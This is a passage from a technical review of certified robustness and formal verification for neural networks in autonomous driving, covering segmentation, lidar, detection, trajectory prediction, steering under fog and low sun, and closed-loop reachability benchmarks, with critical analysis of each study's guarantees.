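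A vaguer label is less informative, and the team's score accounts for this. With 19 classes, a correct label that covers two of them earns

1 − log 2 / log 19 ≈ 0.76

compared with 1 for an exact label. For an emergency stop, "human" may be all that the planner needs, but it says less about speed, since a cyclist moves faster than a pedestrian.

Anani and colleagues also used ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. At a radius of 0.17, the earlier method certified the correct label for 67% of pixels, compared with 89% on Cityscapes. These are among the few certified results from real bad weather, but each certificate covers only faint changes to a photograph already taken in those conditions. It doesn't show that a network that finds a pedestrian in clear weather would still find the same pedestrian in fog.

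More recent work, such as *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), applies conformal methods to segmentation networks, as Tumlin and colleagues did with lung X-rays. These methods can avoid the millions of separate tests because the program samples images at random from the input set and records only the largest change in any pixel's score for each image. A single bound on that change then covers every pixel. As with any conformal bound, rare attacks can still exceed it.

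*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) still calls the robustness of segmentation relatively underexplored compared with classification.

### Lidar point clouds

A lidar scan is a list of points in space, so a certificate can cover every way of moving those points by a limited total distance. Fischer and colleagues tested this on computer-drawn objects from ShapeNet, with 2,048 points on the surface of each. The network had to assign every point to a part of the object. They scaled each object so that its farthest point was 1 unit from the center.

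At a radius of 0.17, the program certified the correct part for 62% of the points, compared with 90% accuracy for an ordinary network. At the largest radius, 1.16, the certified share fell to 11%. If the object is a car whose farthest point is 2.5 meters from its center, a radius of 0.17 allows every point to move by about 9 millimeters, or a single point to move by 42 centimeters while the rest stay in place.

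When the network also received the direction the surface faces at each point, the share at radius 0.17 rose from 62% to 78%. But the certificate assumes that these directions stay fixed while the points move. A car would have to compute them from neighboring lidar points, so errors in the points would also change the directions, and the higher figure may not hold for a real sensor.

The team also reached 69% accuracy with a guarantee against 3D rotations. None of these certificates covers points that appear or disappear, which happens when one object hides another or rain reflects the laser.

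### Moving the camera, or the car ahead

Most changes in a driving scene come from motion. MetaRoom, a dataset for certifying networks against camera movement, contains indoor scenes with 20 labels. The competition that Ladner and colleagues ran in 2026 includes a version of it with 32-by-56-pixel images, in which the camera moves about 0.00001 meters or turns about 0.00025 degrees.

Both the movement and the turn are tiny. Between two frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera, a car at 50 km/h moves about 46 centimeters, which is 46,000 times as far as that movement. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide, the turn shifts the picture by about one four-thousandth of a pixel.

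Larger movements are hard to bound because pixel values don't change smoothly. At the edge of a table, a pixel can switch from the tabletop to the wall behind it. A verifier has to include both values in its range, and more pixels switch as the movement grows.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) mentions two smoothing methods for this kind of problem, camera-motion smoothing and pixel-wise smoothing. Camera-motion smoothing randomizes the camera's position. This works like randomizing the brightness in the dusk example, because two moves along the same line combine into a single move. But the method needs a picture from every randomly chosen position. A program can render these from a three-dimensional model of a room, but a car on the road has only the picture its camera took.

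Adding noise to the pixels avoids this requirement. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *COMMIT* to certify much larger movements, though of the car ahead rather than the camera. They placed a car in front of the test vehicle in the CARLA simulator and either turned it by up to 30 degrees in each direction or moved it to any distance between 10 and 15 meters. The detector had to meet one of two criteria over the whole range: report the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, or place a three-dimensional box with an IoU of more than 0.5.

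A turn of 30 degrees changes the picture far more than any smoothing radius allows, so the program divides it into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees. At each step it runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the picture and the lidar scan. The smoothing radius then only has to bridge the gap between neighboring steps. If the picture changes by at most M₁ across a gap and the lidar points by at most M₂, the median confidence anywhere in the gap is at least as high as the confidence at this percentile of the noisy copies at one of the steps:

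Φ(−√(M₁²/σ₁² + M₂²/σ₂²))

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the noise levels for the two sensors, which the engineer can set separately. If each change is as large as its sensor's noise level, the percentile is about the 8th.

The method measures how much the picture changes from one sampled position to the next, and assumes that no position in between differs by more than that. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption with simulated pictures but did not prove it. Their certificates hold with 95% confidence, compared with 99.9% in Cohen and colleagues' tests.

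The comparison covers one camera-only detector, one lidar-only detector and two that combine both sensors. The table gives the share of 62 scenarios certified for the full range of each movement.

| Detector | Sensors | Car reported, ±30° | Box correct, ±30° | Car reported, 10–15 m | Box correct, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
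| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The team highlights certified rates of 100% for reporting the car and 53.2% for locating it, but these rates come from different detectors, and a planner needs one detector that does both. FocalsConv always reported the turned car, but a planner can't determine the car's position or heading without a correct box. CLOCs did best overall but still lacked a certificate for about half the scenarios on most measures.

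Some of the zeros are real failures, and others may come from loose bounds. The team also tested positions spaced ten times as finely and recorded the worst result. FocalsConv's boxes failed this test in every scenario once the car could turn by 15 degrees, so tighter bounds could not certify any of them. SECOND's boxes stayed correct in 80.7% of scenarios as the distance varied, although none had a certificate. With turns of up to 30 degrees, CLOCs passed the test in 98.4% of scenarios and was certified in 53.2%.

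The scenes were also easy. The images were only 64 by 87 pixels, and all four detectors scored 100% on ordinary simulated scenes. On KITTI, a dataset of real street scenes, MonoCon scored 19% at medium difficulty and the other three scored between 78% and 85%. A certificate for a detector that is always right in simulation may therefore be weak evidence of how the same detector performs on a street.

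### Trajectory prediction

Once a car has detected the people around it, it has to predict where they will walk. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) certified networks that take a person's last 9 positions and predict the next 12, covering 4.8 seconds. The certificate gives a region that each predicted position must stay inside as long as the recorded past positions are off by a total Euclidean distance of no more than 0.1 meters. Spread evenly over the nine positions, this is about 3 centimeters each.

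The input has only 18 numbers, so the noise problem that affects camera pictures largely disappears. The team used median smoothing. Under its formula, the region runs from about the 11th to the 89th percentile of the predictions on noisy copies when σ = 0.08 meters, but only from the 40th to the 60th when σ = 0.4. More noise tends to give a smaller region, but it also blurs the person's path and makes the prediction less accurate. Passing the noisy positions through a standard filter before prediction cut the size of the region by about a third for the same accuracy.

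The tests used recordings of pedestrians in crowds. EqMotion, the most accurate of three networks, predicted a pedestrian's final position with an average error of 1.12 meters, or 1.14 meters after smoothing. With the worst allowed error in the past positions, the certified limit on how far off the prediction could be averaged 2.07 meters, which is enough to reach the middle of a lane from the curb.

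The team also counted how often a predicted path collided with another person. For smoothed EqMotion, this happened in 10.6% of cases, but in 57% of cases another person was somewhere inside the certified region. The second figure is an upper limit on the collision rate, since a path could miss a person inside the region. A planner that kept clear of every such region would often stop unnecessarily.

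Bahari and colleagues got a region with a half-width of 0.51 meters instead of 0.99 by letting the network make 20 predictions and certifying the one closest to the path the person actually took. This is a reasonable way to score a network on recorded data, but a car can't use the method because it doesn't yet know which prediction will be closest.

Chiang and colleagues widened their percentiles to allow for sampling error, but the published algorithm for trajectories computes its limits from 100 noisy copies and takes no confidence level as an input. The limits may be good estimates, but without a stated confidence level they are weaker than the word "guaranteed" suggests.

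The smoothed predictor is faster than the methods behind the camera results. Running all 100 copies took less than 0.1 seconds on a single graphics card, so a car could use it while driving. The certificate covers small errors in where a person was, but not a person the detector missed or one who suddenly changes direction.

### The results side by side

The table lists the largest change certified for each task, along with the success rate where that is useful. For camera motion, it lists the size of the competition problems.

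| Task | Largest certified change | Type of guarantee | Closeness to road conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (Mohapatra and colleagues) | Lightness by 0.33 of full scale, or rotation by 31.5°, on average | Proof, against one wrong label | Real signs, already cropped |
| Object detection (Chiang and colleagues) | 0.1 brightness level per value; certified score 4.2% | Sampling, 99.999% confidence per bound | Everyday photographs, few of them of driving |
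| Segmentation (Fischer and colleagues) | Under 0.1 brightness level per value; 77% of pixels | Sampling, 99.9% confidence per picture | Real street photographs |
| Camera motion (Ladner and colleagues) | 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | Proof, if a verifier succeeds | Small indoor pictures |
| Point clouds (Fischer and colleagues) | Total movement of 1.16 object radii; 11% of points | Sampling, 99.9% confidence per object | Computer-drawn objects |
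| Camera and lidar (Huang and colleagues) | Car ahead turned by 30° or moved by 5 m | Sampling, 95% confidence, with an unproven assumption | Simulator, one car ahead |
| Trajectories (Bahari and colleagues) | About 3 cm per past position | Sampling, no stated confidence | Real pedestrians in crowds |

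## Certified results for steering from camera images

A steering network is easier to specify than a detector because it outputs a single number, with no boxes to match or labels to merge. The width of the lane limits how far off that number may be. A car 2.2 meters wide, centered in a 3.5-meter lane, has 65 centimeters to spare on each side, so a steering error is acceptable if it ends before the car has moved that far sideways.

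The correct steering command is harder to define, since a car that has drifted can return to the center quickly or gently. NVIDIA's engineers had to choose between these when they trained PilotNet, then called DAVE-2. According to *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), they altered camera images to look as if the car had drifted, and labeled each one with the command that would return the car to the center within two seconds. The network's output was 1/r, where r is the turning radius in meters. On a straight road, r would be infinite, but 1/r is zero.

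Researchers therefore usually require the steering command to stay within some distance of a reference, such as the network's own command on the unaltered image, but they still have to choose that distance.

### Earlier work on PilotNet-type networks

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, allowed the steering angle to change by up to 30 degrees when the image was altered. Their verifier, Neurify, analyzed a scaled-down PilotNet with 10,276 ReLUs on ten random road pictures, with up to an hour for each problem. When every pixel value could change independently by one brightness level, Neurify proved that the steering angle stayed within the 30-degree limit for five pictures and ran out of time on the other five. When pixel values could change by two levels, it proved this for one picture, and when they could change by ten levels, it found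 a counterexample for every picture.

The results were very different when all the values changed together, as they do when a whole picture brightens. Neurify then proved that the limit held for all ten pictures at a change of 10 levels, and for three of them at 70. As in Mohapatra and colleagues' traffic-sign tests, whether a network looked fragile or fairly robust depended on the choice of input set.

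*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) describes a tool that shrinks networks to make them easier to verify, and applies it to PilotNet and to DroNet, which also estimates the risk of a collision. For DroNet, the steering limit was 10 degrees under changes of up to two levels. The developer then has to use the smaller network in the car.

*PRIMA* (2021) reports the first analysis of a full-size PilotNet, with 107,032 units. On unaltered test images, the network's average steering error was 7.37 degrees. The PRIMA verifier proved that changes of up to one brightness level could raise this average to no more than 10.17 degrees, so most of the certified error was already present on the unaltered images. Each proof took about 130 seconds. A simpler method proved a bound of 10.35 degrees in under two seconds.

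*Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks in Vision-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that gives probabilistic guarantees that driving networks are robust to image changes too faint for a person to see. Ghalan and colleagues point out that these guarantees don't cover large physical changes, such as a general loss of light.

### Two roads and four networks

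Ghalan's team addressed those larger changes and derived a steering limit from the lane. They used two roads in the CARLA simulator, a highway loop driven in both directions and a 2.3-kilometer lap of an urban arterial with tighter corners. The car was a simulated Tesla Model 3 with one camera. A conventional controller held it at 20 mph (8.94 meters per second), so the network only had to steer, which it did by issuing a new command five times a second. A conventional program drove the car through the arterial's two intersections, which the team excluded from all measurements.

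*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) calls the design of driving networks that are easy to verify an open problem. To address it, Ghalan's team first trained a PilotNet-type "teacher" network for each road, with about 107,000 ReLUs, to imitate a path-following program. Whenever the teacher strayed from the path, the team added the program's correction to the training data. They then trained simpler "student" networks to imitate the teacher, and verified only the students.

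Each road had one student network trained in clear conditions and another trained in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The two highway students had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The arterial students needed larger images to stay in their lane and had 50,944 and 101,888 ReLUs, which made the largest nearly the size of its teacher.

### From clear to fog in one number

At regular points along each road, the simulator produced two pictures from exactly the same camera position, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. The team then defined every blend of the two:

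x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_cond − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The image is clear at s = 0 and shows the full condition at s = 1. As in the dusk example, the input set has only one unknown.

Real photographs would have worked less well. ACDC pairs its street photographs with clear views of the same places, but the two views come from separate drives, so traffic and camera position also differ. Rain was also left out because CARLA draws it with a random element that changes over time, which two fixed pictures can't represent.

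The team bounded the steering over each blend by splitting the range of s into 16 sub-intervals and running CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines, on each one separately. With only four sub-intervals, one bound exceeded the steering limit by 7%. Optimizing the slopes of the lines took far longer and barely tightened the bounds.

### From lane width to a steering limit

The margin on each side of a centered car is half the difference between the lane's width and the car's:

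(3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 m

A small steering error δ, in radians, turns a car with speed v and wheelbase L at a rate of vδ/L. If the error lasts t seconds, the car points vδt/L away from the direction of the lane and moves sideways at v times that angle. Adding up the sideways movement over T seconds gives

y = v²T²δ / (2L)

The team set y to 0.668 meters and solved for δ, with L = 3.005 meters, v = 8.94 meters per second and T = 1.85 seconds:

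δ = 2L × 0.668 / (v²T²) ≈ 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees

The simulated car can steer up to 70 degrees to either side, so the limit of 0.84 degrees is 0.0120 of that maximum. An error of 0.84 degrees moves the car about 20 centimeters in the first second and uses up the rest of the margin in the next 0.85 seconds.

By this limit, Wang and colleagues' 30 degrees is too loose at 20 mph. They trained on recordings of the steering wheel's position, and the steering wheel typically turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels. An error of 30 degrees at the steering wheel is therefore about 2 degrees at the front wheels, enough to take the simulated Tesla out of its lane in 1.2 seconds at 20 mph. A 10-degree limit, about 0.7 degrees at the front wheels, would be strict enough at that speed.

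The same error limit would not be strict enough at ordinary highway speed, because the error the car can tolerate is inversely proportional to the square of the speed v. At 60 mph, with the same T, the car could tolerate an error of only 0.09 degrees. The highway results are for a car traveling at about a third of normal speed.

T stands for how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves its lane. The team estimated T from the highway laps, not from the geometry of the lane, by finding the steering bias at which the car began to leave its lane. They then used the same value on the arterial.

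The last step is to apply the limit to a whole lap. At each position p, the team measured how far the condition moves the command away from the one the same network gives on the clear picture:

Δₚ(s) = δₚ(s) − δₚ(0)

They averaged these deviations over all the positions and certified a network if the average stayed within 0.84 degrees in either direction for every choice of strengths, even when the strength differed from one position to another.

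The arterial had 133 positions, so even ten strengths at each would make 10¹³³ combinations. The verifier avoids trying them all by bounding each position on its own, which works because an average is a sum of separate terms and is largest when every term is largest. This takes 133 × 16 = 2,128 sub-intervals and a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving the same case in simulation.

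### What the team certified

The team drove three laps with each network in each condition. The table shows the car's greatest distance from the lane's center (the limit is 0.67 meters) and whether the network got a certificate. It omits the clear condition, in which every certificate is empty.

| Trained in | Driven in | Highway: distance | Highway: certified | Arterial: distance | Arterial: certified |
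|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Fog | 0.40 m | Yes | Left lane | No |
| Clear only | Night | Left lane | No | Left lane | No |
| Clear only | Low sun | Left lane | No | Left lane | No |
| All four | Fog | 0.11 m | Yes | 0.59 m | No |
| All four | Night | 0.26 m | Yes | 0.30 m | No |
| All four | Low sun | 0.16 m | Yes | 0.67 m | Yes |

The certificates match the driving in all six cases on the highway and in four of six on the arterial. The arterial is the better test, because the team developed the criterion and estimated T on the highway.

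No certified network left its lane on either road, but the certified arterial network used up its whole margin in low sun. The certificate limits only the extra error that low sun causes, and its derivation assumes that the car starts in the center of the lane with all 0.668 meters available. The same network strayed 0.40 meters from the center in clear conditions. Ghalan and colleagues deliberately separate the two errors and rely on the clear-weather laps to check the clear-weather error, but the two add up when the car drives in low sun.

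Both mismatches involve the arterial network trained in all four conditions, which drove cleanly in fog and at night but got no certificate for either. The team found actual counterexamples, which ruled out loose bounds as the cause. They assigned a strength to each position, ran the network on the resulting images, and got an average deviation of 1.18 times the limit for fog and 1.21 times for night, in opposite directions. The property is therefore false for this input set, and no sound verifier could certify it.

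The counterexamples describe very unusual fog. Its density changes between positions about 14 meters apart, always in whichever way pushes the steering in the same direction. Fog in a simulated lap is uniform, and the team found no uniform strength at which this network broke the limit. The verifier could use a smaller input set that fits this case better by averaging its bounds over all positions for one sub-interval of s at a time. The result would cover uniform fog of every strength and exclude patchy fog, and the network might well have passed.

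The team also asked why the arterial was so much harder. Recording it at the highway's picture size didn't bring fog within the limit, and smaller networks had wider bounds for fog, so neither picture size nor network size explained the difference. They attributed it to the road itself, which has longer straight stretches than the highway but much tighter corners, with a minimum radius of 22 to 27 meters compared with 45 to 63. That is plausible, but the two roads differ in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the corners.

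### Failures between the endpoints

The result behind the paper's title concerns the arterial network trained only in clear conditions. In low sun, its average deviation was 0.37 times the limit at full strength but 1.87 times the limit at s = 0.60. In fog, it was 0.69 times the limit at full strength but 1.01 times the limit at s = 0.41. Checking only the two rendered conditions would therefore have certified the network for both.

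The car left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. Those laps were at full strength (s = 1), where the criterion gave 0.69 and 0.37. The criterion missed these failures, and the networks were denied certificates because of other images that the car never encountered. The laps therefore don't support Ghalan and colleagues' conclusion that the failure lay between the test cases, because what happens at s = 0.41 can't explain a failure at s = 1.

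The highway network trained in clear conditions had the same problem in low sun. Its car left the lane when the low sun was at full strength, but the team found no constant strength that pushed the average deviation over the limit, only a pattern of strengths that varied along the road. So in at least three of the five cases in which a car left its lane, the average deviation was acceptable at the strength used in the drive.

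### Averaging over a lap

One likely reason is the averaging, which the team adopted because no threshold on the worst single frame gave the right verdicts. A brief swing to the left followed by one to the right hardly moves the car off its path, so it makes sense for the two to cancel in the average.

But averaging over a lap also lets an error to the left cancel an error to the right minutes later, even if the car has already left the road by then. It also dilutes short errors. The arterial positions are 1.6 seconds apart and span about three and a half minutes of driving, while by the team's own derivation an error at the limit takes the car out of its lane in only 1.85 seconds. An error of twice the limit at four consecutive positions would last about six seconds but raise the lap's average by only 6% of the limit. Averaging over a few seconds at a time would match the derivation better,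 but it would need more closely spaced positions.

### The time constant

The steering limit depends on the square of T, so a small error in T matters. Ghalan and colleagues report that every highway verdict stays the same over a range of T whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. The range includes 1.5 seconds, a typical time for a driver to react to a surprise. They don't claim the same for the arterial road, where the numbers are much more sensitive to T.

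With T = 1.5 seconds, the limit would be about 1.28 degrees, and every deviation would be about a third smaller as a fraction of the limit. The clear-trained network's worst result in low sun would fall from 1.87 times the limit to 1.23 times, which is still too large. Its worst result in uniform fog would fall from 1.01 to 0.66, although shortening T by about a hundredth of a second would be enough to bring it within the limit. The two counterexamples for the other arterial network would fall to about 0.8, so they would no longer justify withholding its certificates.

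### Whether a blend is fog

An equal blend of a clear image and a foggy one shows distant objects more clearly than fog half as dense would, because contrast in real fog falls exponentially with density and distance. Suppose that in full fog a nearby lane marking keeps 81% of its contrast and a distant car keeps 1%. In fog half as dense, they would keep the square roots of those shares, 90% and 10%, but in the blend they keep about 90% and 50%. The lane marking looks right, but the distant car has five times the contrast it should have. A blend of a sunny road and a shaded one is unrealistic in a different way, because it shows the shadows from both images at reduced strength.

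The team had tried a physical formula for this kind of fog and abandoned it. The formula reproduced CARLA's fog reasonably well (R² = 0.85 over the road area), but the network's steering changed far more under the formula than under the rendered fog. This is a good reason to take the endpoints from the simulator, but it doesn't show that the images between them are realistic. The result also suggests that a modest error in the images can change the steering a lot.

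Driving the car at the intermediate strengths would help settle this. A test could render both pictures in CARLA at every step and feed their blend to the network, which would show whether the criterion predicts failures at s = 0.41 and s = 0.60. Rendering fog at several densities would show whether the blends resemble rendered fog. Ghalan and colleagues call their findings at intermediate strengths preliminary and plan to test them in driving.

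### Small students and fixed positions

The certificates apply only to the students, which is acceptable because a student can drive the car without the teacher. A bigger concern is whether students this simple can be trained reliably. The team trained 16 more students for the arterial in all four conditions and tested them against a stricter driving standard. None passed in a total of 83 laps, and every student that reached the fog test failed it. Even the teacher used 70 to 77% of the lane margin in fog, which left its students little room for error.

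All the verified pictures also come from a fixed series of camera positions. The certificates cover every blend at those positions, but no pictures from the 14 meters of road between them or from half a meter to the left, where a steering error would put the camera. From there, the network might correct the error or make it worse.

Ghalan and colleagues partly address this. They checked that the pictures matched what the networks received while driving, and T is meant to account for how errors persist once the car has begun to drift. But T is a single number from one road, and the low-sun laps on the arterial show that it can miss a lot. A proof for the moving car would need reachability analysis, which computes every position and heading the car could reach, and bounds on the steering for the pictures taken from all of them.

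## Proving that the whole vehicle stays safe

Whether a steering error matters depends on the frames that come after it. Suppose the correct command would halve the car's distance x from the center of the lane, and the network's error adds e meters. The distance after the command is then

x′ = 0.5x + e

Suppose a car starts in the center of its lane with 0.67 meters to spare on each side, like the simulated Tesla. One network makes a single error of 0.6 meters and steers correctly from then on. The car's offset is 0.6 meters, then 0.3, then 0.15, and it never leaves its lane. Another network is off by only 0.35 meters, but in every frame and always to the left. The offset grows to 0.35, 0.53, 0.61, 0.66 and 0.68 meters, and the car leaves its lane at the fifth command. A rule that limited the error in any single frame to 0.5 meters would reject the first network and certify the second, even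 though only the second takes the car out of its lane.

A limit of 0.33 meters would be strict enough, because the offset could then never exceed 0.66 meters. But the limit would have to hold in every frame the camera might record. A certificate for one photograph covers only images close to it, and the network's errors take the car to places where the camera records different images. This is why researchers usually state the properties of a controlled vehicle in terms of its state, such as its position and speed, rather than the network's output, as *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) notes.

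### Computing where the car can go

The closed loop is the network together with the vehicle and its surroundings. One step of it is

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, f(c(sₜ, wₜ)))

Here s is the car's state, c is the camera, w is the conditions, such as light and weather, f is the network, and F describes how the car moves until the next command. The loop is safe if the car never reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision, from any starting state in a given set under any allowed conditions.

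Reachability analysis starts with all the allowed starting states, computes a set that contains every state the car could be in after one command, and repeats this for each later command. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the car is safe for as many commands as the analysis covered. The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones because exact sets are too hard to compute, so the car may still be safe even if a computed set contains an unsafe state.

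The excess can grow quickly. In the lane example, suppose the network steers perfectly and the car starts within 0.2 meters of the center. After three commands, the car is within 2.5 centimeters. A crude verifier bounds the command, −0.5x, separately from the offset, and finds that it lies between −0.1 and 0.1 meters. Adding this range to the offset's range gives offsets of up to 0.3 meters, because the sum includes impossible cases in which the car is too far right and steers further right. The next two steps give 0.45 and 0.68 meters, so after three commands the computed set extends outside the lane.

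Linear bounds such as CROWN's avoid this by expressing the command in terms of x, so that the two partly cancel. There is still a gap between the bounds and the network's true output, and it widens as the set does. If the gap adds 20% of the set's width at each step, the width is multiplied by 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and the computed set shrinks. If it adds 60%, the factor is 1.1 and the set grows. Computed sets therefore tend either to stabilize or to grow rapidly.

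Verifiers have several ways to limit how much they overestimate the set of states the vehicle can reach. They can split the starting set into pieces and follow each one. They can also store each set as a Taylor model, which expresses the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval for the error. This preserves the links between quantities from one step to the next. Unrolling several steps into one long calculation keeps more of these links but makes the problem larger. Verifiers can also work backward from the unsafe states to find every state that could lead to them.

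### Two cars on a straight road

The standard driving problem for these tools is adaptive cruise control. It belongs to ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify controlled systems, whose latest results Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. One car follows another on a straight road, and the car in front brakes. The state consists of six numbers, which start in these ranges:

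| | Car in front | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed (m/s) | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 |

The network controls the following car's acceleration. It has five layers of 20 units and receives five numbers: the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front, and the difference in speed. It issues a new command every 0.1 seconds. The car responds with a short delay, described by

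rate of change of a = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001v²

where a is the actual acceleration, a_c is the commanded one and v is the speed. The last term is air drag. The car in front obeys the same equation with a constant command of −2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the following car must satisfy

distance ≥ 10 + 1.4v

where v is its own speed. At 30 meters per second, the required distance is 52 meters.

All four tools in the 2026 competition proved this property, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. The proof covers every combination of starting values in the table over 50 commands, which no number of test drives could do.

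The property is less demanding than it sounds, because the following car could satisfy it just by holding its speed. In the worst case, the cars start 79 meters apart. Over the five seconds, the front car's braking shrinks the gap by about 21 meters, but that car starts at least 1.8 meters per second faster than the following car, which adds 9 meters. The gap would still be about 67 meters, 15 more than required. The proof therefore shows mainly that the network doesn't speed up when it shouldn't. A slightly longer test would have shown whether the network brakes in time, because a following car that held its speed would break the rule before seven seconds had passed.

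The proof also covers only one strength of braking, a quarter of the about 8 m/s² that an emergency stop reaches on a dry road. It assumes the network receives the exact distance to the car in front, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors.

Only two of the competition's 12 problems concern cars, and none of the 12 includes a camera. The table shows how long each tool took to prove some of the 12. A dash means the tool reported no result.

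| Problem | Commands | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.12 s | 0.5 s |
| Car driving to a target | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | – | 7.1 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | – | No proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 30 | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 32.6 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor drone climbing to a set height | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | No proof |
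| Spacecraft docking | 40 | No proof | – | – | No proof |

The two robot rows show how much training affects verification. Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, but the developers trained one on sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified that network about 180 times as fast as the other, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained one. Training on sets of states is the closed-loop counterpart of certified training for image classifiers.

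For the docking problem, simulated spacecraft behaved well, but Sasaki and colleagues write that CORA's computed set "explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove the property only after halving the range of starting speeds. For the drone, JuliaReach succeeded only after narrowing each starting range to a hundredth of its original width.

In another problem, a network must balance a pole on a moving cart for ten seconds, with a new command every 0.02 seconds. CORA was the only tool to report a proof, and only after each of the four starting ranges was cut to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the original set. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high frequency of commands causes the difficulty. The lane example shows how it could. When commands are frequent, each one corrects only a little, say 1% of the offset. Over 500 commands, the true set shrinks to less than 1% of its original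 width. But if the gap in the bounds adds 2% at each step, the computed set grows by 1% per step and ends up 145 times as wide as it began.

The timing of commands can also change whether a property is true. immrax models the network as adjusting its command continuously, while the other three tools hold each command until the next. On a pendulum problem, those three tools proved the property, but immrax found that the same network violated it. A certificate for a car would likewise apply only to the timing used in the proof.

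According to Sasaki and colleagues, none of the networks has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers, and no controller takes more than 12 numbers as input. The list of solved and unsolved problems hardly changed between 2025 and 2026.

### A racing car in a hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) replaced the handful of exact inputs with a lidar sensor. Their vehicle was the F1/10, a model racing car about a tenth the size of a real one, which used the lidar to steer through a hallway. They held the throttle constant, so the network controlled only the steering, and the car's top speed was about 2.4 meters per second.

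Lidar was feasible because a hallway has a simple shape. If the car's position and heading are known, geometry gives the length of every ray. For a wall at distance d, a ray at angle φ from the perpendicular has length

d / cos φ

The team trained a dozen networks in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out commands and adjusts the network to earn more reward. They penalized sharp steering on the straights, partly because smoother steering is easier to verify. They set out to verify that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimeter-wide band would stay at least 0.3 meters from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one right-hand turn and get about halfway down the next hallway.

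The verifier, Verisig, could handle networks with two layers of up to 128 units and about 40 lidar rays, while the full scan has 1,081. If the rays are evenly spaced, neighboring rays at a distance of 5 meters are 2 centimeters apart in the full scan and 59 centimeters apart with 41 rays. The wider spacing makes little difference between flat walls, but a person's legs could fit between two rays.

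Most of the difficulty came from outside the network, which accounted for only about 10% of the verification time. The lidar model was harder. Near a corner, a small change in the car's position can decide whether a ray hits the near wall or the one beyond it. The verifier has to follow both cases, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain rays. Rays almost parallel to a wall are also difficult, because their length changes a lot when the car turns slightly. If the wall is a meter away, turning the car by one degree changes the length of a ray 75 degrees from perpendicular by 27 centimeters, while a ray pointing straight at the wall changes by less than a millimeter.

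The certificate covers one turn. It does not extend to repeated laps because the car enters the first hallway while still gaining speed but enters the next at full speed, outside its original starting set. Since all the turns in the model are identical, a proof for any number of laps would need a second starting set, at full speed, from which the car always returns to that same set one turn later.

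The team then tested the verified networks on the real car. With all the reflective surfaces in the hallway covered, the car drove safely about 90% of the time, and lidar faults caused the crashes. It crashed more often when the surfaces were uncovered. Metal and other shiny surfaces deflect the lidar rays, so the wall appears to have gaps, according to *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023). A network trained in hallways may mistake such a gap for the next turn.

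The proofs were valid under the assumption that every lidar ray returns the true distance, but some of the real lidar's rays didn't. When Ivanov's team added similar faults to the simulation, the simulated car crashed too, so no verifier could have proven the safety property with those faults included. The team tried to train a network that could handle these faults but failed.

### A network that draws the pictures

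A short formula gives the lidar scan in a hallway because a hallway has few walls, but no such formula gives the image a camera records on a street. Researchers have tried three substitutes: a network that generates the images, a geometric model of the scene, and a limit on the perception error that leaves out the images.

Much of this work concerns aircraft. Mitra and colleagues sort the techniques in their survey into nine groups. Researchers have tried four of these groups only on aircraft, three on both aircraft and ground vehicles, and two only on ground vehicles. One of those last two concerns a car and a pedestrian in a city, and the other includes the model racing car. Taxiing aircraft are a convenient test because the controller only has to follow one painted line, and researchers can measure how well it does so by its distance from the line and its heading error.

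*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) introduced the use of generated pictures, with a taxiing aircraft as the example. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce pictures that resemble its training pictures, draws the view from the aircraft. Its generator takes the aircraft's distance from the line, its heading error and two numbers that account for all other variation. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with these four inputs, which a verifier can bound much more easily than a network that takes 128 separate pixels.

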